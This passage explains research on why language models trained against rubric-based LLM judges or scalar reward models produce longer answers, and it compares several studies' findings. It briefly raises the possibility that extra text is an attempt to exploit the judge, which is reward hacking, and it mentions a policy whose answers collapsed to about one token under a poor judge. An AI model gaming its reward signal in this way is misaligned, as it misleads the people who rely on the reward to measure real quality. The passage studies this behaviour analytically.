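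Plesner and colleagues caution that these figures don't show whether the extra text was useful detail, padding or an attempt to exploit the judge. They didn't run a dedicated test for exploitation.

Even a perfectly accurate judge with no length bias could cause this growth, because the reward depends on how many criteria an answer meets. Suppose a question has ten equally weighted criteria. A 1,000-token answer that meets five of them earns 0.5, and a 3,000-token answer that meets eight earns 0.8. Unless a criterion penalises wordiness, extra text doesn't lower the reward and may meet another criterion, so the policy learns to write more.

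A poor judge can also make answers shorter. When the smallest Qwen3 model was trained on the medical questions with LFM2 24B as the judge, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps.

None of these three studies trains matched policies against a scalar reward model and a generative judge and compares the length of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained only with a scalar model, while Liu and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues used only generative judges. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training with a scalar reward model made the average WebGPT answer 2.3 times as long. With generative judges, the legal and financial answers became about 2.6 and 2.0 times as long. But the tasks, policies and length limits differed, so these similar figures don't show that the two kinds of judge encourage length equally.
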